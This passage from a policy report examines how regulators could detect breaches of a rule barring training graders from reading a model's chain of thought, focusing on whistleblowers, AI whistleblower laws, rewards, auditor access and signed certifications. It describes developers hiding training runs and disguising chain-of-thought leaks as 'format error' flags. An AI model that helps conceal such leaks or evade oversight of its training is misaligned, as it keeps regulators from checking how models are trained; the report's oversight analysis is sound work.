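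An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, and that any technique that might do so would destroy the chip. But a network device can use older, simpler chips, whose manufacture the developer and the regulator could supervise jointly.

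## What can insiders reveal that records cannot?

A developer that hides a training run from inspectors still needs people to start it, find chips for it and use the result, and any of them could report it to the regulator.

Employees can reveal training runs or graders that a regulator doesn't know about. If an engineer reports that a team trained a model on rented chips in March, the regulator can ask the cloud company for its records. Employees can also explain records that look innocent. If a program turned the chain of thought into a "format error" flag, as in the earlier example, the engineer who wrote it could say what the flag was for.

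Intent is hard to establish without insiders. If a developer blames a deliberate leak on a bug, the code's history shows who changed the filter and when, but a colleague who attended the meeting about the change may know why. Pressure to skip a step may leave no record if a manager tells a team in person to release on schedule and look into the leak later.

Even a vague report from an employee can save an inspector a lot of work. If a fault affected ten of a run's million attempts, an inspector who samples at random has to read about 260,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the employee names the training environment where the fault occurred, and that environment produced only 2,000 attempts, the inspector can check them all.

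### How often do insiders expose wrongdoing?

The best evidence comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 per cent of detections, auditors for 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, for 7 per cent.

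Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 per cent. Such suits are especially common in health care, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

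Speaking up also hurt employees' careers. Among those whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Those figures cover only detected frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The economists compared how often fraud surfaced at these companies and at others, and concluded that about two-thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected. This estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If it missed some, the undetected share is higher.

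The case of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy is closer to the regulator's problem, because it involved false records of a procedure. In 2004 the company's head of research asked a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data it had submitted to drug regulators. Thakur's team found that much of it was false. He left the company in 2005 and contacted the FDA.

Some of the false records concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength in storage. According to the US Department of Justice, Ranbaxy did some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart as required, after keeping the samples in a refrigerator. An inspector who read only the reported dates would have seen nothing wrong, just as a verifier might see nothing wrong with a training log the developer wrote after the run.

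In 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur first wrote to the FDA, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies as part of a $500 million settlement. Thakur received about $48.6 million under the False Claims Act. If an AI developer's violation took that long to resolve, the developer would have replaced the model in question several times before a court dealt with the case.

### Where can an AI company's staff report?

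As of December 2026, an employee who saw a grader reading the chain of thought could report it to several places, but might have no legal protection for doing so.

| Channel | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law | Employees, but not contractors | Any breach of the law, and for some safety staff also catastrophic dangers | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate. Breaches of the law can go to any government agency |
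| EU law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, if EU law governs their contracts | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in some situations, the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and colleagues who can investigate |
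| Company channels | Whoever the company's policy covers, with a legal minimum in California | Safety concerns and breaches of company policy | Managers and, through them, directors |

In California, what insiders can reveal with legal protection depends on what the developer has promised. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that any employee may report that a large developer has broken its own safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. If the framework said that no grader would see the reasoning, an engineer who reported that a grader had seen it would be protected.

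If the developer had made no such promise, the leak would break no law. The engineer would then be protected only if the job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that the leak created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 covers. Few leaks would meet that test. Even if one did, LawAI notes, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

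An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors, but legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This matters because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

SB 53 favours the employee in court. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway, according to the law's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. But LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, one-hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. The employee can also sue for damages, which may worry a company more than the fine.

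SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its directors every quarter. But anonymity offers little protection if only three people knew about the fault. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who reported it.

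The European Commission opened its own reporting channel at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can send documents, receive updates and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. A regulator investigating a leak could therefore ask its source which training environment to examine.

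Fewer people are legally protected against retaliation than can use the tool. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU's whistleblowing rules, explicit protection for reports of AI Act violations begins on 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI companies' staff, says this protection covers only people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore use the tool but would have to rely for protection mainly on the AI Office keeping the report confidential.

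A leak would not in itself violate the AI Act, but an employee might be able to report a developer for knowingly misdescribing its graders in its technical file.

According to Kodama and Chen, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Some companies also accept reports of breaches of their own rules. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy.

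### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would protect staff nationwide. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, then go to court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs.

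The bill has made little progress on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in support of it. But that committee received the bill in May 2025 and had not acted on it by June 2026, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

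The bill would let people report some dangers that are not yet illegal. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) objects to this wording because the worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A developer that found a leak and repaired only one of ten faulty environments could argue that it had responded appropriately.

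The federal bill would clearly cover a breach of the example rule if the rule were federal law. It would not cover a breach of a state rule as such, because it protects only reports of violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues recommend extending the bill to state AI laws, since states have been legislating faster than Congress. Their analysis comes from AIWI and another organisation, both of which campaign for stronger whistleblower protection.

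### What insiders have said so far

OpenAI's former exit terms are the best-known attempt by an AI company to keep its staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI had made about $1.7 million of his shares depend on that promise. It backed down after press coverage.

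Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, adds that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

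Several others have since resigned with public warnings. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. In September, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left and had written that the company had "thrived by trial and error".

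Such warnings may influence lawmakers, but a regulator enforcing the example rule would need something more specific, such as the name of a run or a grader. Current employees are better placed to provide this, but they have more to lose. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused the executive of sex discrimination, which the executive denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

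### What employees do not see

Insiders can't report an error they haven't noticed. The leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI lasted through several models, apparently without staff knowing, so better legal protection for insiders would probably not have revealed them any sooner. Insiders can help most when a developer is cutting corners or deceiving the regulator, because in both cases some people know about it.

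Each of those people may know only part of the training process. The engineer who maintains a grader may not know which models it trained, and the person who schedules jobs on the chips may see only the jobs' names and sizes. A developer that wanted to hide a violation could divide the work so that few people understood all of it.

Reports can also be wrong. An engineer might find reasoning in a grader's input without realising that it came from a trial run that never changed any weights. A regulator should therefore use a report to decide where to look, then check the committed log or re-run the relevant part of the training. A mistaken report would then take up some of the developer's time but would not lead directly to a penalty.

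The number of potential witnesses is probably falling as AI systems take over more of the work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain.

A violation is generally easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 20 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ.

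Automation could also produce better records. A manager who wants an AI agent to build a forbidden grader has to give it instructions, and the agent's transcript may preserve them more accurately than an employee would remember a conversation. The developer keeps the transcripts and could delete them, so a regulator could require developers to commit to them as the work proceeds, as with the log of graders' inputs.

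### Rewards, auditors and signatures

Lawmakers could pay people who report violations. The SEC already does this for financial misconduct, awarding 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. The same percentages would be less tempting under the state AI laws, because 30 per cent of California's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, far less than the shares Kokotajlo stood to lose. In the EU, 10 per cent of a $300 million fine would be $30 million. The proposed federal law includes no rewards.

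Rewards could also encourage bad behaviour. If the payment rises with the fine, an employee might let a violation continue until it becomes more serious. Others might go straight to the regulator with a fault that the company would have fixed the same day, or send in weak claims hoping to be paid. The regulator could reduce these problems by paying less to people who delayed without good reason and nothing for reports that did not lead to a penalty.

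Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to stop companies from imposing agreements that discourage reporting. The current bills would make such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee deciding whether to report may not know that, or may be unable to afford the legal fight. An SEC rule already prohibits merely imposing such an agreement, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. A ban could still protect companies' legitimate secrets by leaving ordinary confidentiality agreements in force as long as they allowed reports to the authorities. Sayidali and colleagues also want the law to name cancelling shares as a form of retaliation.

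Auditors need protected contact with staff too. SB 53 lists the people to whom safety staff may report catastrophic dangers, and outside auditors are not on the list. A legislature could add them, let them interview staff without a manager present, and forbid the company from asking who said what. Developers might object that employees would reveal unrelated secrets or use the interviews to pursue personal grievances. Auditors could partly answer this objection by limiting interviews to the rule they are checking.

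The auditors' own staff may need protection as well. Gitau and colleagues point out that an employee of an independent testing organisation might discover that a developer had reported its test results selectively. The federal bill would not protect that person against the developer, because the developer is not their employer. The proposed remedy is to cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. The US Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers at public companies, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary.

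That law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' accounts. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A regulator could require similar statements about training. The engineer responsible for each environment would certify that its grader had received no reasoning, the person in charge of the chips would sign a list of every training job, and an executive would certify that nothing was missing.

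Signatures would make it harder to hide shortcuts. A manager who wanted to ignore a leak would have to persuade a named engineer to lie, and the engineer would have a good reason to refuse. The law would have to protect engineers who refuse, which Gitau and colleagues say the federal bill does not explicitly do.

An honest engineer could still sign a false statement, as Anthropic's mistaken beliefs about its own training suggest. Heavy penalties for such mistakes might drive careful people out of the job or encourage them to avoid learning about problems. Executives might also have junior staff sign in order to shift the blame onto them. Signers should therefore state what they checked, for example 1,500 randomly chosen inputs from a particular run, and the law should punish them only if they knew the statement was false or made no serious effort to check it. If AI agents wrote the grader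 and ran the tests, the engineer would need time to check their work before signing.
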